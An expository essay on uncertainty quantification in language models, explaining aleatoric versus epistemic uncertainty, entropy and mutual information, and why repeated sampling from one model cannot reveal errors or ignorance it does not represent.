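# Why repeated sampling from one model cannot reveal uncertainty the model does not represent

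## Two kinds of uncertainty and how they are measured

A large language model is a neural network that computes how probable each possible continuation of a text is. Chatbots use those probabilities to write answers, and a wrong answer is usually as fluent as a right one. Uncertainty quantification is the branch of machine learning that tries to measure how much an answer can be trusted. One of its most widely used methods for language models is repeated sampling, which means running the same question through the model many times and looking at how much the answers vary.

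If a model's answers to the same question vary a lot, there are two possible explanations. The question may have several good answers or an outcome that nobody can foresee, or the model may have learned too little in training to settle on the one right answer. Statisticians call the first kind of uncertainty aleatoric, and it would remain even for a perfect model. The second kind is called epistemic because it comes from missing knowledge, which more data or a better model could supply. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) traces the terms to the Latin *alea*, the rolling of dice, and the Greek *episteme*, knowledge. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) is the standard introduction to the distinction in machine learning. Repeated sampling alone cannot distinguish between the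 two kinds.

### From next-token probabilities to answers

A language model handles text in tokens, units about the size of a word or a piece of one. Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, describe the model as a function: a sequence of tokens goes in, and a probability for every token in the vocabulary comes out. The final step inside the network, which Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues (2025) set out in *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models*, is a softmax layer. It turns the network's raw scores into positive numbers that add up to one. If z(v) is the score of token v, then

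p(v) = exp(z(v)/T) / Σ exp(z(u)/T), with the sum running over all tokens u.

T is the temperature, which the operator sets. To write an answer, a program picks one token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the network again. It can always pick the most probable token (greedy decoding), so that the same prompt gives essentially the same answer, or it can draw tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities (sampling).

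The probability of a whole answer is then a product. Xiao and Wang (2021), in *On Hallucination and Predictive Uncertainty in Conditional Language Generation*, write it as

p(y|x) = p(y₁|x) × p(y₂|x, y₁) × p(y₃|x, y₁, y₂) × …

where x is the prompt and y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the answer. Many current models write a long chain of intermediate text before they give a final answer, and in that case the probability of an answer is the sum over all the chains that end in it. Nobody can list all of these, but the network's weights fix them. The probabilities that one model, with fixed weights and settings, gives to the possible answers to a prompt are its predictive distribution, written p. Sampling estimates it. If 62 of 100 samples answer "insulin", then p(insulin) is about 0.62, give or take 0.05, and more samples narrow the margin.

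Sampling settings such as temperature affect how much the samples vary. Suppose the answer is a single token and the model gives two candidates probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 at temperature 1. At temperature 2, the same scores yield 0.75 and 0.25. The samples vary more although the network has not changed, so a measured spread means little without the temperature that produced it.

Sampled answers also have to be grouped by meaning before they are counted. A model might respond to "What is the capital of France?" with "Paris" five times in ten, "The capital is Paris" three times and "It is Paris" twice. These are three different strings but the same answer. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2026) follows a 2023 method by Kuhn and colleagues, grouping outputs with the same meaning into classes and treating p as a distribution over those classes. This turns question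 answering into an ordinary classification problem. The approach works well for short factual answers but much less well when a response lists several answers, a case that Tomov and colleagues leave to a different framework.

### Entropy and Kullback-Leibler divergence

To compare spreads one needs a number, and the usual choice is entropy:

H(p) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

The term −log₂ p(y) measures how surprising answer y is. It is zero for an answer with probability 1, one bit for an answer with probability 0.5, and about 6.6 bits for an answer with probability 0.01. Entropy is the average surprise of answers drawn from p. It is zero when one answer has all the probability, and its maximum is log₂ K, when K answers are equally likely. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin with a 0.9/0.1 split has about 0.47 bits. Many papers use natural logarithms and report entropy in nats; one bit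 is about 0.69 nats. The ten Paris samples have an entropy of about 1.49 bits if each distinct string counts as a separate answer, and zero after grouping. Entropy after grouping is called semantic entropy.

Entropy describes one distribution. For the gap between two distributions the standard measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

KL(p*||p) = Σ p*(y) log₂ [p*(y)/p(y)]

Here p* is the true answer distribution, which gives the probability that each possible answer is right or occurs. The divergence is the average extra surprise for someone who expects p when the answers come from p*. It is zero only when the two distributions agree, and infinite when p rules out an answer that can occur. It is also asymmetric, which causes a problem later in this report. If the truth is 0.5/0.5 and the prediction is 0.9/0.1, the divergence is about 0.74 bits, but if the two are swapped, it is about 0.53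 bits.

### Two coins with the same probability of heads

Suppose one coin is known to be fair, and another has either two heads or two tails, with equal probability. Before the toss, the probability of heads is 0.5 for both coins. A forecaster who has to state one number will give the same number for both, and each forecast has an entropy of 1 bit.

Still, one toss of the trick coin reveals the result of every later toss, while even a thousand tosses of the fair coin make the next one no easier to predict. Representing this difference requires a second-order distribution, which is a distribution over probabilities. Let θ be the coin's probability of heads. For the fair coin, all the weight is on θ = 0.5. For the trick coin, half the weight is on θ = 0 and half on θ = 1. Averaging over θ gives 0.5 for both coins, so the forecast doesn't show the difference. Tomov and colleagues prove more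 generally that no calculation on the predictive distribution alone can distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty.

The idea is much older than machine learning. In *The Emergence of Probability* (1975), Ian Hacking traced the two meanings of "probability", stable frequency and degree of belief, to the beginnings of probability theory around 1660. Karl Popper pointed out in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959) that we may give a coin a probability of one half of landing heads both before any toss and after a million tosses, so the number cannot reflect the evidence gained in between. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described two urns, one with 50 red and 50 black balls and the other with 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. Many people prefer to bet on the urn with the known mix, whichever colour wins, and no single probability of drawing red from the unknown urn can explain that preference.

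Language models face both aleatoric uncertainty, the kind a fair coin has, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge. Shorinwa and colleagues illustrate the first with the prompt "What will the temperature be tomorrow?" *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) uses the example of a model that has to predict a coin flip, where no extra context or training text would raise its accuracy above 50 per cent. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) also counts ambiguous wording and questions with several valid responses as aleatoric. Its example of epistemic uncertainty is a model trained mostly on English and then used in a language with little text to learn from, where more text in that language would help.

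### Disagreement among plausible models

In a neural network, the weights correspond to the coin's hidden type. Training data rarely determine them completely, so many settings fit about equally well but may answer a new question differently. A posterior over weights is a probability distribution over the settings that remain plausible after training. Nobody can compute it exactly for a large network, so researchers use a handful of models, called ensemble members. They can produce these by, for example, training the same network several times from different random starting points.

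Write p₁ to p_M for the members' predictive distributions and p̄ for their average. The most widely used measure of epistemic uncertainty is then

mutual information = H(p̄) − average of H(p₁), …, H(p_M)

The total entropy, H(p̄), therefore equals the average entropy of the members plus their mutual information. Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, credit Yarin Gal's 2016 work with making this the popular way to split uncertainty into an aleatoric part (the average entropy) and an epistemic part (the mutual information). The split distinguishes the two coins, although both have a total of 1 bit. The fair coin's only plausible θ has an entropy of 1 bit, so its mutual information is zero. The trick coin has two possible versions, each of which lands the same way every time and has zero entropy, so the whole bit is mutual information.

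In an example ensemble of five models, three give answer A a probability of 0.9 and two give it 0.1, with the rest going to answer B. The mean probability for A is 2.9/5 = 0.58, and the entropy of a 0.58/0.42 split is about 0.98 bits. Each member has an entropy of about 0.47 bits, because a 0.1/0.9 split has the same entropy as a 0.9/0.1 split. The mutual information is the difference, about 0.51 bits. If all five models instead gave A a probability of 0.58, the averaged forecast and its entropy would be the same, so someone who saw only that forecast could not tell the two ensembles apart. But each member would then have an entropy of about 0.98 bits, and the mutual information would be zero.

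Xiao and Wang illustrate the same contrast with three tokens. In one case, three predictions each give every token a probability of one third. In the other, each prediction puts 0.98 on a different token. Both cases average to the same distribution, which has about 1.58 bits of entropy, but in the second case about 1.42 of those bits come from disagreement among the predictions.

Mutual information is also the average Kullback-Leibler divergence from each member's prediction to the mean prediction. In the example, the divergence is about 0.36 bits for each of the three members at 0.9 and about 0.74 bits for each of the two at 0.1, which again averages to 0.51 bits. Mutual information therefore measures how much the models' predictions differ from one another, without comparing them to the truth.

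Uncertainty can also be split by variance instead of entropy. Grünefeld and colleagues mainly use variance for the epistemic part, partly because they know of no workable estimator of mutual information for networks as large as language models. For one answer, the total p̄(1 − p̄) equals the variance of the members' probabilities, which is the epistemic part, plus the average of p(1 − p). In the five-model example that is 0.244 = 0.154 + 0.090. Both methods show that the models disagree, but variance classes 63 per cent of the total as epistemic and entropy classes 52 per cent.

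### Distance from the truth

Other researchers mean something else by epistemic uncertainty. Tomov and colleagues start from the cross-entropy, CE(p*,p) = −Σ p*(y) log₂ p(y), which is the average surprise of someone who expects p and gets answers from p*. It splits exactly:

CE(p*,p) = H(p*) + KL(p*||p)

The entropy of the true distribution, p*, is the aleatoric part of the uncertainty, since no model can get below it. Tomov and colleagues define epistemic uncertainty as the rest, which is the model's distance from p*. This definition doesn't involve a second model, but it requires p*, which nobody has in ordinary use.

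When a question has one right answer, H(p*) is zero and the distance is −log₂ of the probability the model gives that answer. For "Which hormone do I lack if I have type 1 diabetes?", the distance is −log₂ p(insulin). For "Which medication should I take for type 2 diabetes?", metformin, sulfonylureas and several other drugs are all plausible, though not equally likely. For such questions, Tomov and colleagues estimate p* by counting how often each answer appears together with the question's key words in English Wikipedia. When the question asks for a princess in the film *Frozen*, the counts are 188 for Elsa and 91 for Anna, so a perfect model would assign them probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33.

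One drawback of this definition is that it penalises a model for mismatched frequencies even when all its answers are correct. In that example, a model that says "Elsa" 99 times in 100 and "Anna" once is never wrong, but its distance from the truth is about 1.3 bits. Tomov and colleagues concede that nobody has shown that language models approach the true frequencies as the training data grow without limit.

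Mutual information measures how much the models that survived training still differ about a prompt, and it can be computed without an answer key. An answer key is needed to compute the distance from the truth, which measures how wrong the forecast is. The table gives both values in bits for the two ensembles above and for a third, in which all five models give A a probability of 0.99.

| Probabilities for A | Total entropy | Mutual information | Distance if only A is right | Distance if only B is right | Distance if the truth is 0.58/0.42 |
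|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.79 | 1.25 | 0 |
| 0.58 five times | 0.98 | 0 | 0.79 | 1.25 | 0 |
| 0.99 five times | 0.08 | 0 | 0.01 | 6.64 | 1.82 |

The top two rows have the same distances whichever answer is correct, although one ensemble is deeply split and the other is unanimous, because the distance depends only on the average forecast and both ensembles have the same average. In the bottom row, the models agree almost perfectly. If B is correct, this is a confident error, with nearly all the probability on the wrong answer. The mutual information is zero, but the distance is the largest in the table.

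Mutual information can also be high when the distance is zero. Tomov and colleagues describe an ensemble in which each member is certain of a different answer, while in truth all the answers are equally likely. Mutual information is then at its maximum, but the average forecast is uniform and matches the truth exactly. This cannot happen when there is only one right answer. Mutual information never exceeds the entropy of the average forecast, and an average with high entropy has to give the right answer a low probability, so strong disagreement then implies a large distance. But the distance can also be large when the members disagree only weakly, as the bottom row of the table shows.

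Authors sometimes conflate how far a forecast is from the truth with how much plausible versions of a model disagree. Shorinwa and colleagues illustrate epistemic uncertainty with the seventh decimal digit of the square root of 2, which GPT-4o mini gave as 6 instead of 5. The model certainly lacked knowledge, and its forecast was some distance from the truth. But a single wrong answer is no evidence about whether several plausible versions of the model would have disagreed about the digit.

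It is possible to put both quantities into one equation. Alamri and colleagues draw answers from each member's own distribution and score them by their surprise under the truth. The average score splits into three terms:

KL(p̄||p*) + mutual information + average entropy of the members

If the truth is an even split, the divided ensemble gives 0.02 + 0.51 + 0.47 = 1 bit and the unanimous one at 0.58 gives 0.02 + 0 + 0.98 = 1 bit. The last two terms come from the models alone. The first, the divergence, which Alamri and colleagues call the bias, requires outside information. The usual decomposition does not measure correctness because it omits this term, the one that compares the forecast with reality. The divergence here runs from p̄ to p*, the reverse of the direction Tomov and colleagues use, so it becomes infinite if the models give any probability to an answer that the truth excludes.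 For a question with one right answer, it is infinite unless the forecast gives that answer a probability of 1. The three-term equation is therefore better suited to questions that leave several answers open.

### Whether the distinction holds up

Some researchers have concluded that the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is itself at fault, because at least two incompatible quantities are called epistemic uncertainty. The main example in a position paper by Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents*, is in effect the trick coin, in which a learner has narrowed θ down to 0 or 1. Measured by mutual information, this learner's epistemic uncertainty is at the maximum, because the two candidates contradict each other completely. Under the axioms of Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying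 Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, epistemic uncertainty shrinks as the set of plausible models shrinks. It should therefore be close to zero for this learner, which has only two candidates left, and highest for a learner that finds every θ equally plausible. Mutual information reverses this order, giving 1 bit for the trick coin and about 0.28 bits for the learner with every θ still open. Other researchers measure epistemic uncertainty by how far the input lies from the training data, which can't be calculated for the coin without knowing those data.

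Aleatoric uncertainty has a similar problem. If someone fits a straight line to data that follow a curve, even infinite data will not remove the resulting error. Kirchhof and colleagues report that some authors therefore class this error as irreducible and aleatoric, while others class it as epistemic because a more flexible model would remove it.

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) argues that the field uses two words for more than two concepts, which seems right as far as it goes. The paper separates a model's own uncertainty, its performance against outside data, and the dispersion in those data, and it treats the entropy terms as estimators that can be badly wrong. For the learner with every θ open, the mutual information of 0.28 bits estimates how much uncertainty further tosses will remove. The true figure is zero if the coin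 turns out to be fair and 1 bit if it is the trick coin. In the paper's simple simulations, where everything could be computed exactly, mutual information was a poor estimate of the long-run reduction in uncertainty when data were few. It was closer to the information that one further observation would provide about the model's parameters. The paper suggests that this is why mutual information works well for choosing which data to collect next, where it beat plain entropy in the experiments.

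*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that the field's usual measure of epistemic uncertainty, mutual information, can contradict its usual definition, the part of uncertainty that shrinks with more training data. The proof uses two types of input. Type 0 labels are fair coin flips, while every type 1 label equals the same hidden bit, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The learner trains only on type 0 inputs and must then predict the label of a type 1 input. The mutual information between that label and the hidden bit is 1 bit, so the measure classes all of the uncertainty as epistemic. A single type 1 observation would remove this uncertainty, but a million training examples leave it at 1 bit because none of them carries any information about the hidden bit. The definition therefore classes none of it as epistemic.

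Young accepts the reply that "reducible" always meant reducible by some data or other, but then the definition has to name the data. This gives three categories: aleatoric uncertainty, epistemic uncertainty that more of the same data would reduce, and epistemic uncertainty that only data from elsewhere would reduce. The counterexample is extreme because it has no type 1 data at all. If a small share of the training set is type 1, the uncertainty does eventually shrink, but it barely changes until the number of examples is large compared with one over that share. This looks like a realistic situation for a language model and a fact that its training text hardly mentions. Bickford Smith and colleagues reach a compatible position by a different argument, since their definition of reducible uncertainty also requires a stated policy for gathering data.

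*Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, a 2025 ICLR blog post by Kirchhof and colleagues, reports a finding by Mucsányi and colleagues that aleatoric and epistemic estimates had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999 across twelve methods. If one estimate rises whenever the other does, computing both adds very little. This is stronger evidence against the estimators in use than against the concepts, because the two kinds of uncertainty may be distinct even if these estimators fail to separate them.

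The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is even less clear in conversation. Suppose a user asks when the first Harry Potter film came out but does not name a country. No amount of training would settle the answer from those words alone, so the uncertainty seems aleatoric. But a chatbot can remove it by asking which country the user means, which makes it seem epistemic. Kirchhof and colleagues conclude that the labels become subjective for such agents, and they would prefer research on missing information and follow-up questions. Engineers reached a similar view of their own models long ago. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) describes the boundary as a decision about where to stop refining an analysis. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* points out that even a fair coin toss could be predicted better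 than chance by someone who knew the coin's exact physical state. Some authors have stopped using the distinction. *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation* (2026) drops it as often unclear and, for many practical purposes, irrelevant, and *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) finds it too crude for language models, though perhaps important as a conceptual foundation.

One reason to keep the distinction is that its boundary, although it moves with the set-up, is not arbitrary once the set-up is fixed. For one prompt, one body of training data and one class of models, it is a matter of fact whether plausible models disagree and how far their average lies from p*. The underlying idea, as *JUCAL* (2026) states it, is that someone who knew the true answer distribution for an input would have no epistemic uncertainty about it, even if several answers kept some probability.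 Alamri and colleagues argue that the rival formulas are not really rivals, since each follows from a choice of how to score predictions. They also cite a defence of the distinction by Sale and colleagues (2026), who attribute the trouble to the limits of current mathematics. Even Kirchhof and colleagues do not want to abolish the terms. They grant that the distinction is useful in training, above all for choosing which examples to label next, and ask authors to define what they mean each time.

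There is also modest evidence that the split reflects a real difference in generated text. Xiao and Wang trained ensembles of each of four image-captioning models and checked which words in the captions named things that were not in the picture. The correlation with these errors was between 0.27 and 0.36 for mutual information and between 0.13 and 0.30 for the members' average entropy. Both correlations are weak, and the gap is negligible in one model, but mutual information had the higher correlation in all four.

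## The argument that repeated samples reveal only one distribution

The argument against reading a model's ignorance off its repeated answers is short enough to set out in full:

1. Answers from separate contexts, with the weights, prompt and settings fixed, are independent draws from the same predictive distribution, p.
2. Whatever an analyst computes from those answers depends only on p and on the luck of the draw, and more answers only reduce the luck.
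3. The same p fits different states of knowledge and different truths.
4. Therefore no number of answers can show which state of knowledge produced them, or how far p lies from the truth.

### More samples, same distribution

Repeated samples are independent because each run starts from the same prompt with no memory of earlier runs, and only the random numbers differ. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) derives formulas for panels of independent voters and identifies repeated sampling from a fixed model as the case where they hold exactly. These conditions can fail in practice if a provider updates the model or changes how its servers run it between samples, or if a program lets the model see its earlier answers. The argument doesn't cover several answers in one context, which can carry extra information.

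If the draws are independent, their order is irrelevant and all the information is in the counts. The probability of any set of counts follows from p and the number of draws. The same is true of anything an analyst derives from the counts, such as the majority answer, the number of distinct answers or the semantic entropy. For an answer y, the share observed in n samples has a standard error of

√(p(y)(1 − p(y))/n)

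At p(y) = 0.9, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.095 for 10 samples and 0.0095 for 1,000. Taking a hundred times as many samples gives one more decimal place of p(y), and the formula does not depend on whether y is true.

### One distribution, two possible truths

The same forecast can come from different states of knowledge, as in the earlier example of a fair coin and a coin with two identical faces. *From Predictions to Decisions* (2021) makes this point with a lopsided coin. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021) makes it about conventional neural networks, whose prediction for a single image can be the same whether the image is truly ambiguous or the network has had too little data.

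Tomov and colleagues give a proof, only a few lines long, for the distance from the truth. Let p be any predictive distribution over K possible answers, where K is at least 2. The aim is to find two possible truths that lie at very different distances from p.

If the true answer distribution p* equals the model's distribution p, then KL(p*||p) is zero. In that case, all the spread in the samples is aleatoric, and the model has nothing left to learn about the question.

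Now suppose that the only right answer is the one to which the model gives the lowest probability, p_min. The distance is then −log₂ p_min. Since the K probabilities add up to 1, p_min is at most 1/K, and the distance is at least log₂ K.

Any uncertainty score that uses only p has the same value under both truths. For example, if a model gives four answers probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.07 and 0.03, its distance from the truth may be zero or about 5.1 bits. The proposition guarantees a gap of at least 2 bits for four answers, and exactly 2 bits only when p is uniform.

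This is a result about guarantees. It doesn't consider how likely the two truths are, and with a well-trained model the least probable answer will rarely be the right one. A score computed from p can therefore still correlate with error across many questions. The proof also needs the analyst not to know how ambiguous the question is. If there is certainly only one right answer, p* cannot equal p unless the model is certain as well, and a large spread then does indicate a large distance. Tomov and colleagues also consider the opposite case, in which the analyst knows that all K answers are equally likely. The distance is then

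−log₂ K − (1/K) Σ log₂ p(y)

and anyone who has p can calculate it.

For example, Toney-Wails and Wails (2025), in *Certain but not Probable?*, told GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat to flip a coin and reply only with the result. Each model answered "heads" in all ten samples, five for each of two wordings, with a probability of nearly 1. The samples show that p is far from an even split, but only to someone who already knows that coins are fair. It is also doubtful that the probability reflects any belief about coins, because "heads" is a good response to "Flip a coin", and p is a distribution over what the model writes, which need not be its forecast of what happens in the world.

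### A weak conclusion and a strong one

The argument alone supports the weak conclusion that repeated samples cannot show how much of their spread comes from ambiguity in the question and how much from the model's ignorance. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* (2025) criticizes semantic entropy and similar methods for measuring overall confidence without showing where the uncertainty comes from. This limitation may be acceptable to someone who only wants a rough signal for when to check an answer.

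When a model is confidently wrong, its samples show hardly any spread. If it gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.98, the probability that ten samples all return that answer is 0.98¹⁰, or about 0.82. The entropy is only about 0.14 bits if a single alternative has the remaining probability, while the distance from the truth is at least 5.6 bits. A hundred samples would probably include one or two different answers, but they would only confirm that the leading answer has a probability of about 0.98, and they would look the same if that answer were right.

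How much this matters depends on how often models put nearly all their probability on a wrong answer, which has to be measured. In *Semantic Energy*, Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested two models on Chinese and English question-answering datasets. They report that in some datasets, when all the samples for a question agreed, the answer was wrong nearly half the time. Semantic entropy is zero whenever all the samples agree, so it cannot rank the right answers in this group above the wrong ones. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) cites earlier work in which consistency-based detectors did worse than chance on errors that a model repeats. Agreement also doesn't always mean that a question has only one right answer. Tomov and colleagues found that the entropy of instruction-tuned models, which are trained further to follow requests, fell to zero on most questions, including ones with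 several right answers.

### Ten samples are not ten witnesses

Agreement among ten people is strong evidence if they reached their views separately. Suppose ten witnesses answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 80 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. If both answers were equally likely beforehand, one yes makes the odds four to one in favour of yes. Each further yes multiplies the odds by four, so if all ten witnesses say yes, the odds are 4¹⁰ to one, or about a million to one.

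If a single witness who is also right 80 per cent of the time replaces the ten and gives the same answer ten times, her first answer makes the odds four to one that she is right. Her other nine answers don't change the odds, because she would have repeated the first whether it was right or wrong.

Sampled answers are independent once p is fixed, but they are still like the single witness because any mistake in p is the same in every run. Only the random numbers are new. For example, a model might give the right answer a probability of 0.98 on 80 per cent of yes-or-no questions and 0.02 on the rest. Ten identical answers are equally likely on both kinds of question, so when all ten agree, the odds that they are right are still four to one, as they would be with a thousand.

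Sasahara and colleagues show where the witness formula goes wrong. If each of K voters has the same chance r of being right on a given question, and they vote independently, a unanimous panel is right with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − r)/r)^K)

This approaches 1 quickly when r is above one half, but nobody can tell from the votes alone whether r is above one half for the question at hand, because a panel can be unanimous whether its answer is right or wrong.

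*Odds Law* (2026) has a more general result, for voters who are independent apart from some factor they share. As the number of votes grows, the majority's error rate approaches the probability that the shared factor has pushed the voters' accuracy below one half. For the imaginary model that is 20 per cent, however many samples anyone draws. The paper also works out how many independent votes n correlated votes are worth, judging by how closely the vote share settles around its average:

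n / (1 + (n − 1)γ)

where γ is the correlation between any two votes. The result can never exceed 1/γ. At a correlation of 0.5, ten votes count as 1.8 and a million count as 2. In the imaginary model γ is about 0.88, so no number of samples is worth more than 1.13 independent votes.

Researchers who use language models to predict elections have run into this problem. Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026), in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 profiles of real American survey respondents and asked how each had voted. For the 2020 election, they ran each of 5,141 profiles five times. All five runs agreed for 99.6 per cent of respondents, and about 85 per cent of the predictions were right. If the runs had that accuracy and their errors were independent, all five would have been wrong together for fewer than one respondent. The published figures imply that this happened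 for about 760. Majority voting over five runs also did not significantly change the largest error for any racial group in any of the three elections they studied.

In a further test, the prompt contained only one attribute, such as the voter's gender. Claude gave the same answer in all 20 repetitions for every group. This assigned each gender entirely to one candidate and exaggerated the real gap between them by a factor of about 18. Voters who match such a sparse profile actually split fairly evenly, so the samples revealed neither the aleatoric uncertainty nor the error.

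Voting over samples is still useful because it finds the model's most probable answer more reliably than a single draw does. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this method, known as self-consistency, as a weak verifier built from the model's own distribution. On a yes-or-no question, the majority of 101 samples is right about 98 per cent of the time if the right answer has a probability of 0.6, and wrong equally often if that probability is 0.4. The samples typically split about 60 to 40 in both cases.

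### Three senses of "not represented"

The claim that a model does not represent its uncertainty can mean at least three things, and the argument has different consequences for each.

The model's ignorance may be blended into p so that nobody can separate it out again. A Bayesian will object that p already contains this ignorance, because an ideal Bayesian learner averages over its whole posterior, and any disagreement there spreads out its forecast. This is correct for the total uncertainty. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) gives the exact relation for a calibrated model, one whose probabilities match the observed frequencies. The entropy of the model's predictions, averaged over all contexts, equals the aleatoric part plus an epistemic part, which is the information in the context about the next token that is missing from the prediction.

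But the total entropy does not determine how much of it is aleatoric and how much is epistemic. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.5 to each outcome of a thousand fair coin tosses, and to each answer to a thousand yes-or-no questions about facts it never learned. If half of the correct answers are "yes", the model is calibrated on both sets, and its average entropy is 1 bit on each. That bit is entirely aleatoric for the tosses and entirely epistemic for the questions. The equation also describes an average over contexts, so a model can satisfy it and still be badly wrong about a particular prompt. Finally, an ordinary chatbot is one trained network, and it is a further assumption that training makes it behave like an average over many plausible networks. The frequency of confident errors is a reason to doubt that assumption.

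Second, the network's internal states may hold information that p does not express. *Inside-Out* (2025) looked for such information by generating 1,000 answers to each question and ranking candidate answers with a method that uses the model's internal computations. On 56 per cent of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong. On 9 per cent, the internal method ranked the true answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it. An answer that never appears in 1,000 draws very likely has a probability below 0.003, so more sampling would at best have confirmed that the model almost never gives it.

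The softmax step discards some information because its result depends only on the differences between the raw scores. Scores of 12 and 10 give the same probabilities, 0.88 and 0.12, as scores of 2 and 0. Ma and colleagues therefore used the size of the raw scores to judge questions on which all the samples agreed. On such questions, semantic entropy has an AUROC of 0.5, the same as guessing, while the raw scores reached between 0.59 and 0.67. This modest gain shows that the network contained relevant information that the sampled answers did not. The result is consistent with the argument, which concerns observers who see only the answers.

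Finally, the information may be absent altogether. Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, use the question "What did Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study conclude about mitochondrial decay?" In one possible world the study exists, and an honest model should report its conclusion. In another it does not, and the model should decline to answer. If the model's behaviour depends only on the question, its distribution over responses is the same in both worlds. To be honest within an error margin of ε, the model would have to give the right answer with probability at least 1 − ε in the first world and decline with probability at least 1 − ε in the second. When ε is below 0.5, these probabilities add up to more than 1, so no single distribution can meet both requirements. Mason and Anand add that no amount of data from such a model would be enough to distinguish the two worlds.

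The theorem applies to more than language models, since a person who had never heard of Dr. Yamamoto would be in the same position. Mason and Anand propose giving users the token probabilities along with the text, and in their tests the entropy of those probabilities helped identify wrong answers across many questions. It could not help with this example, because a network with the same weights and the same prompt computes the same token probabilities in both worlds. Training several models separately on the same data might still reveal ignorance of the study, because they would all lack the fact but might invent different answers.

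### Temperature, rewording and reasoning traces

Raising the temperature makes answers more varied, but it only transforms what the network already computes. At temperature 2, a 0.98/0.02 split between two one-token answers flattens to 0.875/0.125. The chance that ten samples all give the leading answer then falls from about 82 per cent to 26, so rare alternatives are easier to find with few samples. However, the spread grows by exactly the same amount whether the leading answer is right or wrong. In longer answers the temperature acts on every token, and the effect on whole answers is harder to predict, but the same weights still determine all the scores.

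A better objection is that the prompt can be reworded. Each wording has its own predictive distribution, so comparing several provides information that no number of samples from one wording contains. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) used three prompting methods with the same model to classify speakers in recordings of city council meetings. Between 24 and 30 per cent of each method's errors were unique to it, and a majority vote was right 87.7 per cent of the time, more often than any single method. But each of the remaining errors, 70 to 76 per cent of each method's total, was also made by at least one other method. All three methods used the same weights, so anything the model had learned wrongly was present under every wording.

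*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) examined repeated runs of GPT-4.1 by several people under varying conditions on GPQA, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. The model was unanimously wrong for every person on 28 per cent of the questions, and for at least one person on 50 per cent. The paper acknowledges that some of these cases may be faults in the answer key. Many confident errors therefore persisted across the changes, though many others did not. An error that disappears under rewording does not necessarily indicate missing knowledge. When the options were reordered, the smaller GPT-4.1 mini still tended to avoid option D whatever it contained, which reflects the layout of the question rather than its scientific content.

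A new wording may also have almost no effect, or increase the error. When Toney-Wails and Wails asked for a *fair* coin, the probability of GPT-4.1's answer fell from nearly 1 to 0.999. After Qi and colleagues told Claude not to under-represent the preferences of the voter's racial or ethnic community, the largest error for any racial group in its 2020 predictions rose from 12.4 to 25.8 percentage points. Disagreement between wordings is therefore worth investigating, but it doesn't separate ignorance from sensitivity to phrasing, and wordings that agree may all share an error.

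Final answers reached through different chains of reasoning are still draws from p, because p already sums over all the possible chains. Counting these answers is therefore not the same as counting the results of separate investigations. A person who reads the chains does learn more than someone who only counts the answers, and may even spot a faulty step.

Reasoning does change p itself, but not always in a way that makes errors easier to notice. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched the reasoning mode on and off with the weights fixed and collected 74,944 samples on five benchmarks. With reasoning on, two independently drawn wrong answers were more likely to be the same in all ten comparisons. The pattern also held in all nine comparisons restricted to the problems that each mode got wrong. The overall harm was smaller than this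 suggests, because reasoning also reduced the number of problems on which the diversity of answers could affect the result by a factor of 2.7. Althoubi also found that a high probability for the answer predicted that it was right with reasoning off but wrong with reasoning on, so a confidence threshold that works in one mode may select incorrect answers in the other.

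## When disagreement among samples does indicate ignorance

When a question has exactly one right answer, any probability a model gives to another answer is a mistake, so sampled answers that vary widely in meaning indicate poor knowledge of the right one. If the samples agree, their answer is probably right, as long as confident errors are rare. Sampling is useful under these conditions, and researchers have mostly tested it under them. Tomov and colleagues observe that nearly all evaluations of uncertainty methods for language models use questions with a single answer.

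### How semantic entropy works

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, proposed semantic entropy as a way to measure this variation without counting differences in wording. The method needs only one model and no further training:

1. Sample several answers to the same prompt.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each entails the other, meaning that each follows logically from the other.
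3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group and compute the entropy of the totals.

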